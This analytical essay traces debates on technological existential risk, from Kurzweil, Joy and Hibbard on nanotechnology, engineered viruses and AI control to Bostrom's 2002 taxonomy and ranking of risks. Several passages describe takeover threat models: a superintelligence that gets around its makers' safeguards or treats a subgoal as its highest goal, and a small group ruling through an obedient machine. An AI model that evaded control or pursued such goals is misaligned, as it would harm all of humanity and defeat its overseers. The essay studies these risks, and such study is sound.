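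Kurzweil was inconsistent about how close the danger was. In 2000 he wrote that a routine laboratory would "soon" have the means to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. In 2005 he wrote that the means had existed in college laboratories since the 1980s. If the later statement is right, thousands of people had the means for twenty years and didn't use them, which suggests either that hardly anyone wanted to or that making such a pathogen was much harder than he thought.

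### Why Kurzweil opposed broad bans

Kurzweil rejected relinquishment of a whole field such as nanotechnology. He argued that a ban would deprive sick people of cures and that the danger would remain, because the work would continue underground. "Less stable, less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, would then be the only people with deadly expertise. Max More had made much the same objection that spring. Kurzweil added that a ban would have no clear target, since many industries would arrive at nanotechnology just by continuing to make their parts smaller.

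To support this, Kurzweil quoted a passage saying that medicine depends on chemistry, physics and computer science, and on expensive equipment that only a rich and technologically advanced society can supply. He then revealed that Kaczynski had written it, a device he had also used in his 1999 book. He agreed with Kaczynski that nobody could keep the good parts of technology and throw away the bad, but they disagreed about whether technology as a whole was worth having.

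Kaczynski's point counts against the warning about terrorists. If advanced technology needs a rich industrial society behind it, a terrorist cell working in secret after a ban would lack most of what it needed and would have to rely on whatever had leaked out before the ban. In 2005 Kurzweil changed his example to "rogue states", which is much stronger because a state can supply its own laboratories and specialists, as the Soviet Union did.

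By then the two men's views were fairly close. Joy had become a venture capitalist whose investments included nanotechnology. He told Kurzweil in an e-mail that he had never meant broad relinquishment, only limits on technologies that are too dangerous, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Kurzweil thought they still disagreed only about "granularity", meaning how narrowly to draw the limits.

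### Fine-grained relinquishment and the broadcast architecture

Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers give up particular designs while the field as a whole carries on. His main example was a Foresight Institute guideline that forbids artificial replicators that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. It grew out of a February 1999 workshop in Monterey, California, in which Merkle and Drexler, a co-founder of the institute, took part. Under other provisions, designers should make replicators traceable and share the manufacturing technology, where possible, only with people who accept the rules. The ban on such replicators at least answers Dertouzos's complaint that nobody can say in advance what to forgo, because an inspector could examine a design and judge whether it broke the rule.

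Kurzweil also favoured a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions. A bacterium carries its whole genome, so it can reproduce wherever it finds food. Drexler's assembler of 1986 also carried its own instructions, as did the self-replicating lunar factories that engineers designed for NASA in 1980. Robert Freitas and Merkle pointed out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that this is not logically necessary. In what Merkle called the "broadcast architecture", an ordinary computer outside the system holds the plans and sends them out in small steps. Each constructor can do little more than receive and carry out a simple instruction, such as to move its arm one nanometre to the left. In an early version that the book describes, the instructions travel as sound. Copying stops if the signal is cut off, and a constructor that escapes from the factory receives no instructions.

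A constructor without a computer inside it can also be smaller and simpler than a general-purpose assembler, so engineers might adopt the design even if they cared little about safety. Freitas and Merkle claimed in the same survey that the design "virtually eliminates" the chance of replication outside a highly artificial setting. Kurzweil wanted a secure central server to send the codes, so that it could withhold them from anyone making unwanted copies.

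Kurzweil conceded that living things can't use the broadcast architecture, because they carry their own genes. He suggested that nanotechnology might eventually replace the DNA in cells with codes that could come from a server. In 2005 he imagined a tiny computer in every cell that would receive wireless instructions and stop a cancer from growing. But an attacker could still make a virus with ordinary genes, and in 2000 Kurzweil thought an engineered virus was the most immediate danger.

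Even for nanotechnology, these rules mainly prevent accidents. Kurzweil acknowledged in 2005 that the guidelines would probably stop the accidental release of a replicator but that a determined opponent might defeat every layer of protection. Someone could alter a replicator so that it kept the codes and passed them to its copies. A designer could give each machine too little memory to hold the full code, but the attacker could add more. Encrypted codes with an expiry date would help for a while, but people had already stripped such protection from music files easily. An attacker who could build a replicator from scratch wouldn't need the broadcast architecture at all.

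For deliberate attacks, Kurzweil relied on police surveillance and on technological "immune systems" that find and destroy a replicator after somebody releases it. He noted in 2000 that intelligence agencies already used computers to search telephone calls for particular words. By 2005, he expected dust-sized spying devices before the end of the decade. He also expected people to have software running in their brains in the 2020s, and thought governments would sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor it. He admitted that the potential for abuse was obvious. Trei had feared that Joy's essay would help people who wanted to restrict privacy, and Kurzweil's alternative was at least as useful to them.

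### The computer-virus analogy

Joy thought defences would fail against anything that copies itself. Kurzweil answered with the example of computer viruses, which copy themselves and hadn't existed a few decades earlier. When they first appeared, people feared they would destroy the networks they spread through, but an industry grew up to supply antivirus programs and updates that kept them mostly under control. Kurzweil put the damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit people got from computers and networks. He gave no calculation, and when he repeated the argument in 2001 and 2005 he wrote only of "a small fraction".

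Even if the figure is right, it is an average over many small attacks, and such an average provides very little information about a rare attack that kills everyone. Suppose a technology's small incidents do damage equal to 0.05% of its benefit each year, and the technology also carries a 1% chance each year of an outbreak that ends humanity. The chance of getting through twenty years without the outbreak is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the most likely record after twenty years is an average loss of 0.05%, the same as if no such outbreak were possible. The chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

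Computers also recover in ways that people don't. A company can wipe an infected machine and restore its files from a backup, and an antivirus firm can send a fix to millions of customers within days. The firm doesn't have to be ahead of the attackers, because it can study a virus after the first few thousand machines fail and still protect the rest. Kurzweil hoped to keep defences a step ahead of destructive technologies, or at least no more than "a quick step behind". That delay is tolerable with software, but with a contagious and deadly biological virus it could mean millions of deaths.

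Kurzweil expected the objection that computer viruses aren't lethal, and thought the point supported his argument. Because viruses rarely kill anyone, he argued, more people are willing to write them, and everyone else is fairly relaxed about the problem. If a replicator could kill on a large scale, fewer people would release it and the response "on all levels" would be far more intense.

The first half of this answer is probably true, and it means that p, the chance that a capable person attacks, is much lower for plagues than for computer viruses. Most people who write a virus to show off would stop if they thought it would kill. But Joy's argument was about the people who would go ahead because they want to kill, such as the members of Aum Shinrikyo.

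The second half depends on when the response comes. Kurzweil was encouraged by the response to SARS, the respiratory disease that spread from China in 2003. Scientists sequenced the virus within 31 days of the outbreak, which quickly led to a test, and health authorities contained the disease with the help of quarantine and face masks. But nobody had designed SARS to spread. It didn't pass easily through the air, and Kurzweil himself observed that an engineered virus might have a longer incubation period and kill nearly everyone it infected. Against such a virus, most of the effort would have to come beforehand, when the danger is still hypothetical and other things compete for the money. Kurzweil's own book reports that public health authorities had proposed for many years to test random blood samples for unknown pathogens, but the programme had never received adequate funding.

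Kurzweil (2001) proposed a programme of defensive research in *Are We Becoming an Endangered Species?*, at a debate with Joy in Washington National Cathedral two months after the attacks of September 11. The programme's budget would equal those of the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, the main American funders of basic science and medicine. For every dollar people spent on new technologies, they would spend another on protection from them. He denied that defence is necessarily weaker than attack and said the reality was "more complex", but his only evidence was again the computer virus. He conceded that the damage would not have been small if someone had released the viruses of 2001 on the computers of six or seven years earlier. Defences had coped because attacks improved gradually, but defenders might not get as much practice against an engineered pathogen.

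By 2003 Kurzweil was still optimistic, but his tone was more urgent. Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) quotes him as writing that nobody could stop the GNR technologies and that developing defences was "a race, and there is no alternative".

### What *The Singularity Is Near* offered against each danger

Chapter 8 of the 2005 book is Kurzweil's fullest account of the subject. It runs to about 35 pages and is quite specific about genetics and nanotechnology.

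Kurzweil called biotechnology the immediate challenge and wanted the government to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defences. Most of the money would go to antiviral medicines that work against many diseases, because there would be no time to develop a separate treatment for each new virus. He thought RNA interference, a way of blocking chosen genes, was especially promising. He also wanted regulators to approve treatments faster, since scientists developing defences need approval from the Food and Drug Administration and bioterrorists ignore it. Programmers who wrote antivirus software had faced almost no regulation, so he admitted that he was less confident about defences in biology. This difference is a serious weakness in his analogy with computer viruses.

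Kurzweil calculated how quickly self-replicating "nanobots", or molecule-sized robots, could consume the biosphere. He took the carbon in all living things to be about 10^45 atoms and assumed each nanobot would need about a million of them, so consuming the biosphere would take 10^39 nanobots. A single nanobot would multiply to that number in about 130 doublings, since 2^130 is roughly 10^39. At 100 seconds per doubling, this takes about three and a half hours. The exact amount of carbon hardly matters. If the estimate is a thousand times too high, the nanobots need ten fewer doublings and finish about 17 minutes sooner.

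In practice the nanobots would also have to travel, and Kurzweil thought they would take weeks to circle the globe, during which people would notice them. So he imagined a cleverer attack, in which the nanobots first spread everywhere while using only one carbon atom in every thousand trillion. Then they all multiply where they are, destroying everything in about fifty doublings, or some ninety minutes. Gray goo was originally a story about an accident, but this version sounds much more like the work of an enemy, because someone has to design the nanobots to delay the destruction until they have spread.

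Nobody could begin to build a defence in ninety minutes, so Kurzweil wanted an immune system of protective nanobots in place before such an attack became possible. Joy objected that this system might attack the biosphere instead of protecting it. Kurzweil replied that people get autoimmune diseases but would still die within weeks without an immune system. His reply is partly fair, but a fault in a planetary immune system could kill everyone, while an autoimmune disease can kill only the person who has it.

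Freitas thought factories that don't copy themselves could produce enough defenders, but Kurzweil expected the defenders would eventually have to replicate too, and he made this an exception to the Foresight guideline. Defenders that can replicate are also open to misuse. In an imaginary conversation at the end of the chapter, Charles Darwin asks what happens if a hacker tells the defenders to replicate without end. Kurzweil's character answers, "we'll have to be careful about that, won't we?"

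Kurzweil gave AI much less space. He wrote one paragraph on "strong AI", his term for machines at or above the human level, three on protection from it, the last item in his list of recommendations, and some passing remarks. He thought it impossible to control a greater intelligence by technical means, since it would always find a way around measures devised by a lesser one. He considered Yudkowsky's proposals for Friendly AI useful for discussion but unable to guarantee anything. His own strategy, which he admitted was vague, relied on an open market, in which people would accept or reject each small step, and on a society that cultivated tolerance and liberty and so passed them on to AI. He expected AI to be part of people's bodies and brains, and to reflect human values "because it will be us".

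Kurzweil's discussion of AI is oddly brief, given that he ranked it above the other two dangers. He expected the danger from engineered viruses to end in the 2020s, when nanobots would be able to destroy any virus. Nanobots in malicious hands would then be a greater risk, until strong AI could stop them. "Unfriendly" AI would be "an even more compelling existential risk". Each defence is a more powerful technology than the last, and each creates the next danger. At the end of the imaginary conversation, Kurzweil's character says that strong AI will protect people from malevolent nanotechnology. Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, adds, "Assuming it's on our side," and Kurzweil's character agrees.

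So in the long run Kurzweil's answer to misuse depends on solving the control problem, and he had no technical proposal for that. Anyone who accepted his sequence had a good reason to work on its last step first. Others had already drawn this conclusion, but Kurzweil didn't. His dates were also badly wrong. Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, told a committee of Congress that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s, yet the antiviral nanobots that were supposed to end the first period of danger still don't exist, and highly capable AI has arrived first.

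### Hibbard on the neglect of AI

In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, called the book good but said it failed to address the dangers of AI. He was puzzled that its pages on dangerous scenarios covered genetic engineering and nanobots but left out AI, which he considered a much greater danger than viruses or nuclear weapons.

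Part of Hibbard's criticism concerned people with too much power. Kurzweil had written that AI would reflect our values because it would be us, and Hibbard asked, "But which of us?" He expected the wealthy and powerful to benefit first, and everyone else later if the powerful allowed it. Without regulation, he argued, the intelligence gap between some people and others could exceed the gap between people and their pets, while everyone kept their competitive instincts. Whether the rich improved their own brains or just owned machines that served them would make little difference. Kaczynski's scenario of a small elite in charge of the machines was similar, in that the machines do what their owners want. This comes close to AI misuse, though Hibbard's powerful people may only be selfish.

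Hibbard also disputed the claim that no technical strategy could work. A greater intelligence may well be able to get around any barrier, but it will do so only if it wants to, so he proposed designing AI that doesn't want to. His position seems to me stronger in principle, because Kurzweil treated every safeguard as a barrier around a machine and overlooked the possibility of choosing its goals. But it leaves open how to give a machine such goals and check that it has them, which is most of the control problem.

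Hibbard recognized that some people would break the rules and build dangerous AI. He wanted AIs that complied with regulation to help find and eliminate those that didn't, and noted that Kurzweil recommended much the same for biotechnology and nanotechnology. Kurzweil had admitted that defences against viruses and replicators would be very hard to build but insisted that people build them anyway, and Hibbard saw no reason to give up sooner on AI.

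### The 1918 influenza genome

Hibbard also accused Kurzweil of inconsistency. In the book Kurzweil had opposed secretive government programmes to control AI, but in October 2005 he and Joy asked for more secrecy about a virus.

Government and university scientists had spent a decade reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and the US government had put its full genome in GenBank, a public database. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005) reports that Kurzweil called for the genome's removal on 9 October, and mentions the threat of accidental release from a laboratory as well as deliberate use. Eight days later, he and Joy argued for removing it in The New York Times.

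Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, called publishing the genome of the 1918 flu virus "extremely foolish" and compared the genome to the design of an atomic bomb. They thought the genome was more dangerous for two reasons. First, someone using it would not need rare materials, as a bomb-maker would. They wrote that making the virus from scratch would be difficult, but that modifying an ordinary flu virus by giving it the eight genes from 1918 would be easier. Second, a bomb in a modern city might kill a million people, while a highly contagious virus could kill tens of millions or more. The article applies Joy's argument of 2000 to a specific file published online, this time with Kurzweil as co-author.

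The scientists had good reason to publish the sequence. They hoped it would help others detect and defend against future pandemics, and the journal Science made its release a condition of printing the paper. Kurzweil and Joy thought researchers could get most of the benefit without publication of the full sequence. The journal could print particular findings, such as a mutation that might partly explain why the virus was so deadly, and scientists who gave suitable security assurances could see the rest. Kurzweil and Joy also wanted international agreements among scientific organizations to limit such publications, and "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against biological threats.

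This is fine-grained relinquishment, since it withholds one genome and leaves the rest of virology unrestricted. Hibbard was a little unfair to describe it as a preference for secretive government programmes. But it fits poorly with the computer-virus analogy. In the book, Kurzweil had explained that people controlled computer viruses because the necessary knowledge was widely available to responsible practitioners, and that restricting it would have slowed their work. Virologists could say the same about the genome. Kurzweil could answer that vetted scientists would still have access, but antivirus programmers never needed permission, and he had counted that freedom as a strength.

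It is also unclear how much publication helped a would-be attacker. Much of the decade's work went into recovering the sequence from old tissue, and anyone could now skip that part. An attacker would still have to build a working virus and keep it alive, which takes practical skill. As far as anyone knows, nobody has attacked with the 1918 virus since, although twenty years without an attack are weak evidence here, for the same reason as in the calculation above. When Kurzweil put the article on his own site in December 2020, during another pandemic, he wrote that the issue was just as important as in 2005.

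### Defensive AI as a weapon

In 2005 Kurzweil had described strong AI as protection from malicious nanotechnology. By 2024 he was worried about how people might use such an AI. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an extract in TIME from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) asked what would happen if people authorized an AI to stop an incoming nuclear attack. They would have to decide how much discretion to give it. He thought an AI general enough to succeed would also be able to attack, and that AI in general could likewise be used to help or to harm. For example, a drone that carries medicine to a hospital cut off by rain could later carry a bomb there.

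This is AI misuse, and it weakens his earlier account of defence. A vaccine protects people without giving its owner a means of attack, and antivirus software is nearly as harmless. But if the best defence is a general intelligence, a country that builds one to protect itself looks to its neighbours as though it is arming, which gives them reason to build their own. Kurzweil expected military powers to have strong incentives to race, because superintelligence could be decisive in war. He also doubted that a country would want to honour a ban on autonomous weapons if its enemies didn't.

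Kurzweil connected the two dangers more clearly than he had in 2005, writing that an arms race makes misuse more likely and also makes people more likely to neglect aligning AI with human interests. He now mentioned technical research with approval, including "eliciting latent knowledge", an attempt to get an AI to reveal everything relevant it knows instead of what it thinks people want to hear. But he still argued that market acceptance of each step gave grounds for hope, and that AI would reflect our values because in an important sense it would be us. He did not answer Hibbard's question, raised nineteen years earlier, about which of us it would be.

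Kurzweil came closest to an answer when he hoped that people would distribute the powers of AI broadly, so that its effects would reflect the values of humanity as a whole. That would make it harder for the elite Kaczynski described to rule everyone else. But it would also give many more people a powerful technology, which is what Joy had feared most. Kurzweil acknowledged in the same passage that AI can make people more intelligent whatever their values are.

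## Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks

In the 2002 paper that defined existential risk, Bostrom ranked the dangers by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, whereas Kurzweil listed them in the order he expected them to arrive. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, write that the study of existential risk became a unified field with this paper.

Bostrom, who was at Yale when the paper came out, had presented an earlier version in Palo Alto in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which existed largely because of nanotechnology. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice on the institute's website, he wrote that the draft gave destructive uses of nanotechnology "particular attention", and he wondered whether it could become a white paper for the institute. He also thanked Joy for discussions. Given this history, it isn't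 surprising that the paper put nanotechnology first, though Bostrom had arguments for doing so.

### What counts as existential

Bostrom described the size of a risk by its scope, intensity and probability. Scope is how many people the risk affects, and can be personal, local or global. Intensity is how badly it affects them, and is either endurable or terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Having your car stolen is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable.

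Bostrom's "terminal" category includes outcomes that the victims survive. His examples for a single person include life imprisonment, and humanity could likewise survive an existential disaster with its prospects permanently ruined.

This is a very high bar. Neither a world war with conventional weapons nor a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would meet it, because humanity could eventually recover. In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods find this callous. They argue that people who commit genocide are trying to remake the human condition permanently, and that this ought to count. Bostrom had written that calling a risk endurable doesn't make it acceptable, but he also called the worst disasters of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", which understandably offended people.

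The high bar also affects how misuse ranks, because the mass killing that Joy feared need not end humanity. An engineered virus that killed a billion people would be an existential disaster only if the survivors never recovered. Two people who agreed on every fact about terrorism could still rank it differently if one counted deaths and the other counted only the permanent loss of humanity's future.

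Bostrom judged probability by the best subjective estimate available at the time. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counted the first test as the earliest existential risk created by people, because nobody could rule it out at the time. By this standard, a danger can belong on the list before anyone knows whether the technology will work, as with assemblers and superintelligence.

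In the journal version, Bostrom added that people can't deal with existential risks by trial and error, because there is no opportunity to learn from the errors. The antivirus firms in Kurzweil's comparison did have that opportunity.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes, with names inspired partly by T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

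A bang is a relatively sudden disaster in which intelligent life from Earth goes extinct, for example because replicators eat the biosphere. In a crunch, people survive but never reach "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of people made far more capable and long-lived by technology. This could happen if civilization collapsed and the survivors couldn't rebuild it because earlier generations had used up the easily reached coal and oil.

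In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises but achieves only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. One example is a world that a single intolerant government rules forever. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization gradually loses the things that people value. Bostrom's main example is evolutionary. Some people spend part of their resources on "hobbies", such as play, while others spend everything on becoming more productive. If nobody restrains the competition, the second group may eventually crowd out the first, and the winners may not even be conscious. This could happen without anyone intending harm, as in Moravec's story of competing robotic industries.

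Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs, and he thought shrieks had "substantial probability".

As Beard and Torres point out, these classes sort risks by outcome, regardless of cause or who is responsible. The definition of a bang explicitly covers both accidents and deliberate destruction, so a terrorist with nanobots and a programmer who makes a mistake appear on the same list. One cause can also appear in several classes. Nuclear war is a bang if it kills everyone and a crunch if the survivors never rebuild. A badly programmed superintelligence appears among both the bangs and the shrieks, and a footnote to the crunches describes one that holds humanity back indefinitely.

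Sorting risks by outcome is useful for judging how much humanity could lose. It is less helpful for deciding what to do, because a terrorist and a faulty machine could both cause human extinction, but better policing wouldn't prevent the programming error. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković grouped risks by cause in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the book they edited in 2008, and put hostile acts in a separate part.

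### The eleven bangs

The table lists the bangs in Bostrom's order, from most to least likely to cause extinction. The last column, which is not in his list, names the person or thing that would cause each disaster.

| Rank | Bang | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | A malicious person, or states at war |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | States at war |
| 3 | We are living in a simulation and it gets shut down | Other (whoever runs the simulation) |
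| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | A machine with wrong goals |
| 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent | A malicious person, or an accident |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("gray goo") | An accident |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | Other (unknown) |
| 8 | Physics disasters | An accident, for example in a particle accelerator |
| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | Nature |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | Nature |
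| 11 | Runaway global warming | An accident (a side effect of greenhouse gases) |

Bostrom wrote that he meant the order "more to provide a basis for further discussion than to make any firm assertions". *Endgame Philosophy* criticizes him for giving no probabilities for the separate entries. Without them, a reader can't tell whether he thought the misuse of nanotechnology was only slightly more likely to end humanity than a badly programmed superintelligence, or ten times as likely. The third entry depends on his argument that people may be living in a computer simulation. Without that entry, superintelligence would be third.

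The ranking also covers only the bangs. Nearly all the danger from nanotechnology falls in that class, while some of the danger from superintelligence falls among the shrieks. If Bostrom had added up all the risks from superintelligence, the total might have exceeded the risk from nanotechnology even in 2002. He gave no figures that would settle this, but fourth place on the list probably understates how much he worried about AI.

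The mistake he had in mind was to "elevate a subgoal to the status of a supergoal". Someone who asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem values the answer only as part of a life that includes many other things. If solving the problem is the machine's highest goal, it has no reason to preserve anything else, including the person who asked. Bostrom gave very little weight to the film version, in which people fight a conventional war against robots about as clever as they are. He suspected that such stories distort people's judgement, because a disaster seems more plausible if it would make a good film. Stories about villains also make better films than stories about misplaced subgoals, but Bostrom didn't apply this point to his own ranking.

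Bostrom didn't explain why he ranked engineered disease below superintelligence, but he may have been ranking risks by their chance of causing extinction. To cause extinction, a virus would have to reach every remote island and research station and kill nearly everyone there, since a few thousand survivors might be enough to start again. Replicators that consumed the biosphere would leave nobody anything to eat, and a superintelligence could look for survivors. Bostrom saw "no guarantee" that medicine would keep pace with engineered diseases, and noted that the mousepox virus killed half the vaccinated mice. But like Kurzweil, he thought nanomedicine might eventually end the worry about biological weapons.

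### Malice and accident in nanotechnology

Bostrom's first entry starts from much the same reasoning as Joy's essay, that a killer with nanobots would need no rare materials or large factories. Bostrom also thought a destructive nanobot would be considerably easier to develop than a defence against it, leaving a "period of vulnerability" during which the technology had to be kept out of the wrong hands.

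Even a defence that could stop terrorists wouldn't remove the danger from states. Bostrom cited the physicist Mark Gubrud's argument that nanotechnology would be more destabilizing than nuclear weapons, because two rivals would each have strong incentives to keep building more weapons and, in a crisis, to attack first. Bostrom added that the nuclear arms race happened even though people had predicted it. The entry at the top of the list therefore includes wars between governments as well as attacks by a lone killer, and the danger of war may partly explain its high position.

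Bostrom ranked gray goo sixth and called it "accidental misuse", though by this report's definitions it is an accident, not misuse. He placed it below malicious use for essentially the reason Drexler gave, and cited him: responsible engineers can prevent such accidents, but an attacker would leave out the precautions. One precaution Bostrom listed was designing nanobots so that almost any mutation stops them from working.

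Bostrom conceded that accidents can be hard to separate from deliberate harm in practice. Nuclear reactors have no chance of destroying the planet, but governments also used nuclear technology to build weapons and kept large arsenals ready to launch at short notice, which created a risk of accidental war. The same could happen with nanotechnology if armies wanted it for unavoidably dangerous purposes. Nobody would intend such a disaster, but people would have deliberately built the weapons that caused it.

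A state might even make its weapons less safe on purpose. Bostrom used the economist Thomas Schelling's phrase for this, a "threat that leaves something to chance". A government that threatens to destroy the world over a small dispute may not be believed, because it would destroy itself too. It can more credibly threaten to let a crisis become so dangerous that a catastrophe might happen without anyone ordering it. Such a catastrophe would be an accident resulting from a risk that someone chose to take.

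### Shrieks and the misuse of AI

Human intentions matter more in the shrieks. Bostrom listed the "transcending upload" first, an upload being a human mind transferred from a brain to a computer. It would be easier to improve than a brain, by running it faster, adding computing power or streamlining its design. A more intelligent upload might then find ways to improve itself further. If this happened suddenly, a single upload could become superhumanly intelligent while everyone else stayed much the same, and it could stop anyone else from uploading. The world might then reflect only the preferences of "one particular egoistical upload".

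This is an odd case of misuse because the person who does the harm is also the machine, so it has no separate owner to disobey.

The next shriek is flawed superintelligence, in which a badly programmed machine takes over and pursues its mistaken goals. This is the same control problem as before, but here some form of posthumanity exists afterwards.

The paper's clearest case of AI misuse comes under the third heading, "Repressive totalitarian global regime". Bostrom imagined a lasting, intolerant world government, perhaps with mistaken religious or ethical beliefs, that allows only a very small part of the good a posthuman world could contain. A small group could create such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. If the machine appeared suddenly and was powerful enough to take over the world, the future might reflect only the "idiosyncratic values"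 of its owners or designers. Bostrom added that whether this would be a shriek depends on those values.

The scenario requires the machine to obey. Vinge had thought that a superhuman machine couldn't be anyone's tool, which would rule out this kind of misuse. Bostrom thought that its makers could choose its goals, at least in principle, so he had to consider who the makers would be.

The group's members might sincerely believe that they were saving everyone. This makes the case harder to classify, because misuse is harm that people do on purpose, and sincere fanatics don't think they are doing harm. But calling it misuse seems reasonable, because they deliberately overrule everyone else, and a machine that worked perfectly would help them do it.

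Bostrom's remedy for the evolutionary whimper was to restrain competition everywhere, for instance by taxing it, to protect people who have hobbies from more efficient competitors. He thought this might require a "singleton", a single independent decision-maker at the highest level of organization. It could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and it could contain a great variety of groups. But if a few people chose its goals for themselves, it could also be the repressive regime he warned about.

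None of Bostrom's scenarios involves someone using an AI weaker than a superintelligence as a weapon. He came closest in a footnote about technologies that increase intelligence. He admitted that they can make "evil persons better at pursuing their wicked ambitions", and that dictators could abuse surveillance. He compared this to people using hammers to crush skulls, and still thought both technologies were worth promoting.

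### The 25 percent estimate

Bostrom wrote that one could estimate the total risk directly by listing every way humanity might fail, giving each a probability, and subtracting the sum from one to get the chance of success. In the paper, he instead discussed the separate dangers informally and then considered more indirect arguments.

One of these began with the absence of any sign of aliens. If many planets are like Earth, some step between lifeless matter and a civilization that spreads through space must be extremely improbable. This step, known as the "Great Filter", may be behind us, for instance if life hardly ever begins, or ahead of us, if nearly every advanced civilization destroys itself. Bostrom thought the evidence was consistent with a filter in the past, so the argument provided little information about humanity's chances. He thought finding independently evolved life elsewhere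 would be bad news, because the early steps would then look easier and the filter would more probably be ahead of us.

Bostrom's subjective opinion was that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He said that the subject would deserve very serious attention even if the probability were only about 1%.

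The 25% figure is hard to use because Bostrom gave no time span. Assuming a constant yearly risk, 25% over one century is about 0.29% a year, and 25% over five centuries is about 0.06% a year. Elsewhere he wrote about the greatest risks over "a couple of centuries or less", but he didn't say that the estimate applied to that period.

The 25% also covers crunches, shrieks and whimpers, so it isn't an estimate of extinction and isn't really comparable with Leslie's 30 percent. People still confuse such outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) criticizes public debate for often treating mass death, the collapse of civilization, extinction and a permanent loss of control as the same thing. Bostrom also didn't divide the 25% among the causes, so there is no way to extract a figure for misuse.

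### Whose idea of a good future?

Bostrom admitted that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. Cremer and Kemp (2024) based their main criticism in *Democratising Risk* on this difficulty. They were writing from within the field. When they first posted the paper in 2021, Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom had founded, and Kemp was at a similar centre in Cambridge.

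Cremer and Kemp argue that Bostrom's original definition of existential risk depends on transhumanism, the view that it is valuable for people to use technology to become something more than human. By that definition, they write, it would be an existential disaster if people lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without much new technology, just as it would be if they soon went extinct in a nuclear war. They think most people would find that strange. They also ask how drastic a loss has to be, and how certain its permanence, to count as existential, and they say researchers can't assess risks rigorously without answers.

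The criticism also bears on Joy's proposal. "Technological arrest" is one of Bostrom's crunches, and he wrote that without technology the chances of avoiding existential risks would be "nil". This follows from his definition, which counts never reaching posthumanity as an existential disaster. Giving up so much technology that people could never become posthuman would therefore cause such a disaster. Giving up only self-replicating nanobots would be different, and by 2005 Joy wanted limits of roughly that kind.

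The best reply comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defined an existential risk in *The Precipice* (2020) as one that threatens humanity's long-term potential, meaning the whole set of futures open to it. Ord thinks people don't have to agree on the best future yet, and should first make humanity safe and then take a long time to decide together what they want. Cremer and Kemp answer that people can't know which losses to prevent until they know which futures are worth having. They grant that there are some futures almost nobody wants, and that an asteroid could remove many good ones.

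Ord's reply works well for extinction and for a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow, because both take the choice away from everyone who comes later. It also suggests that the people in the example of the billion peaceful years would keep their potential for as long as they could return to developing technology whenever they liked. But the reply doesn't establish how drastic a loss has to be, so two careful researchers could still disagree about whether a particular world government was a shriek.

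A simpler and less controversial definition would count only extinction, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes that "existential risk" should primarily mean this. Bostrom's ranking of the bangs would not change, since it was already about extinction. But the definition would exclude his clearest case of AI misuse, in which a small group chooses a superintelligence's goals, because everyone might survive under that group's rule.

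The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" is also a problem because it could include a superintelligence built on Earth. If one killed every human, intelligent life from Earth would arguably not be extinct, yet Bostrom listed this outcome among the bangs. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) avoids the problem by defining the risk in terms of humanity, which is what most people worry about.

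### Force against states that refuse controls

Bostrom's most drastic recommendation was about the misuse of nanotechnology. He asked readers to suppose that a leading laboratory has just built a general assembler, and that other laboratories will soon have their own because most of the research is public. Designs for dangerous replicators may already be on the internet, and a reliable defence will clearly be much harder to build. The technology would soon reach "rogue nations" and hate groups, and perhaps eventually "lone psychopaths", and sooner or later one of them would destroy the biosphere.

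Like Joy, Bostrom concluded that the technology must not spread, but he wanted to control it only until defences were ready. Countries could keep their assemblers if they limited how they used them and accepted thorough monitoring. A coalition would press any country that refused to comply, and use force if that failed. He argued that a decision to go ahead without adequate regulation "must be interpreted as an act of aggression", because it would endanger the rest of the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He thought the attack should be no larger than necessary, and suggested that it might be right to compensate the country's people, many of whom would bear little or no blame. He also wanted the public to discuss this beforehand, since the first clear demonstration of the danger might kill everyone.

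The proposal answers More's objection that relinquishment needs everyone's consent. But it could work only early on, while assemblers were confined to a few laboratories that an army could find. Once thousands of people had assemblers, there would be no particular country to attack.

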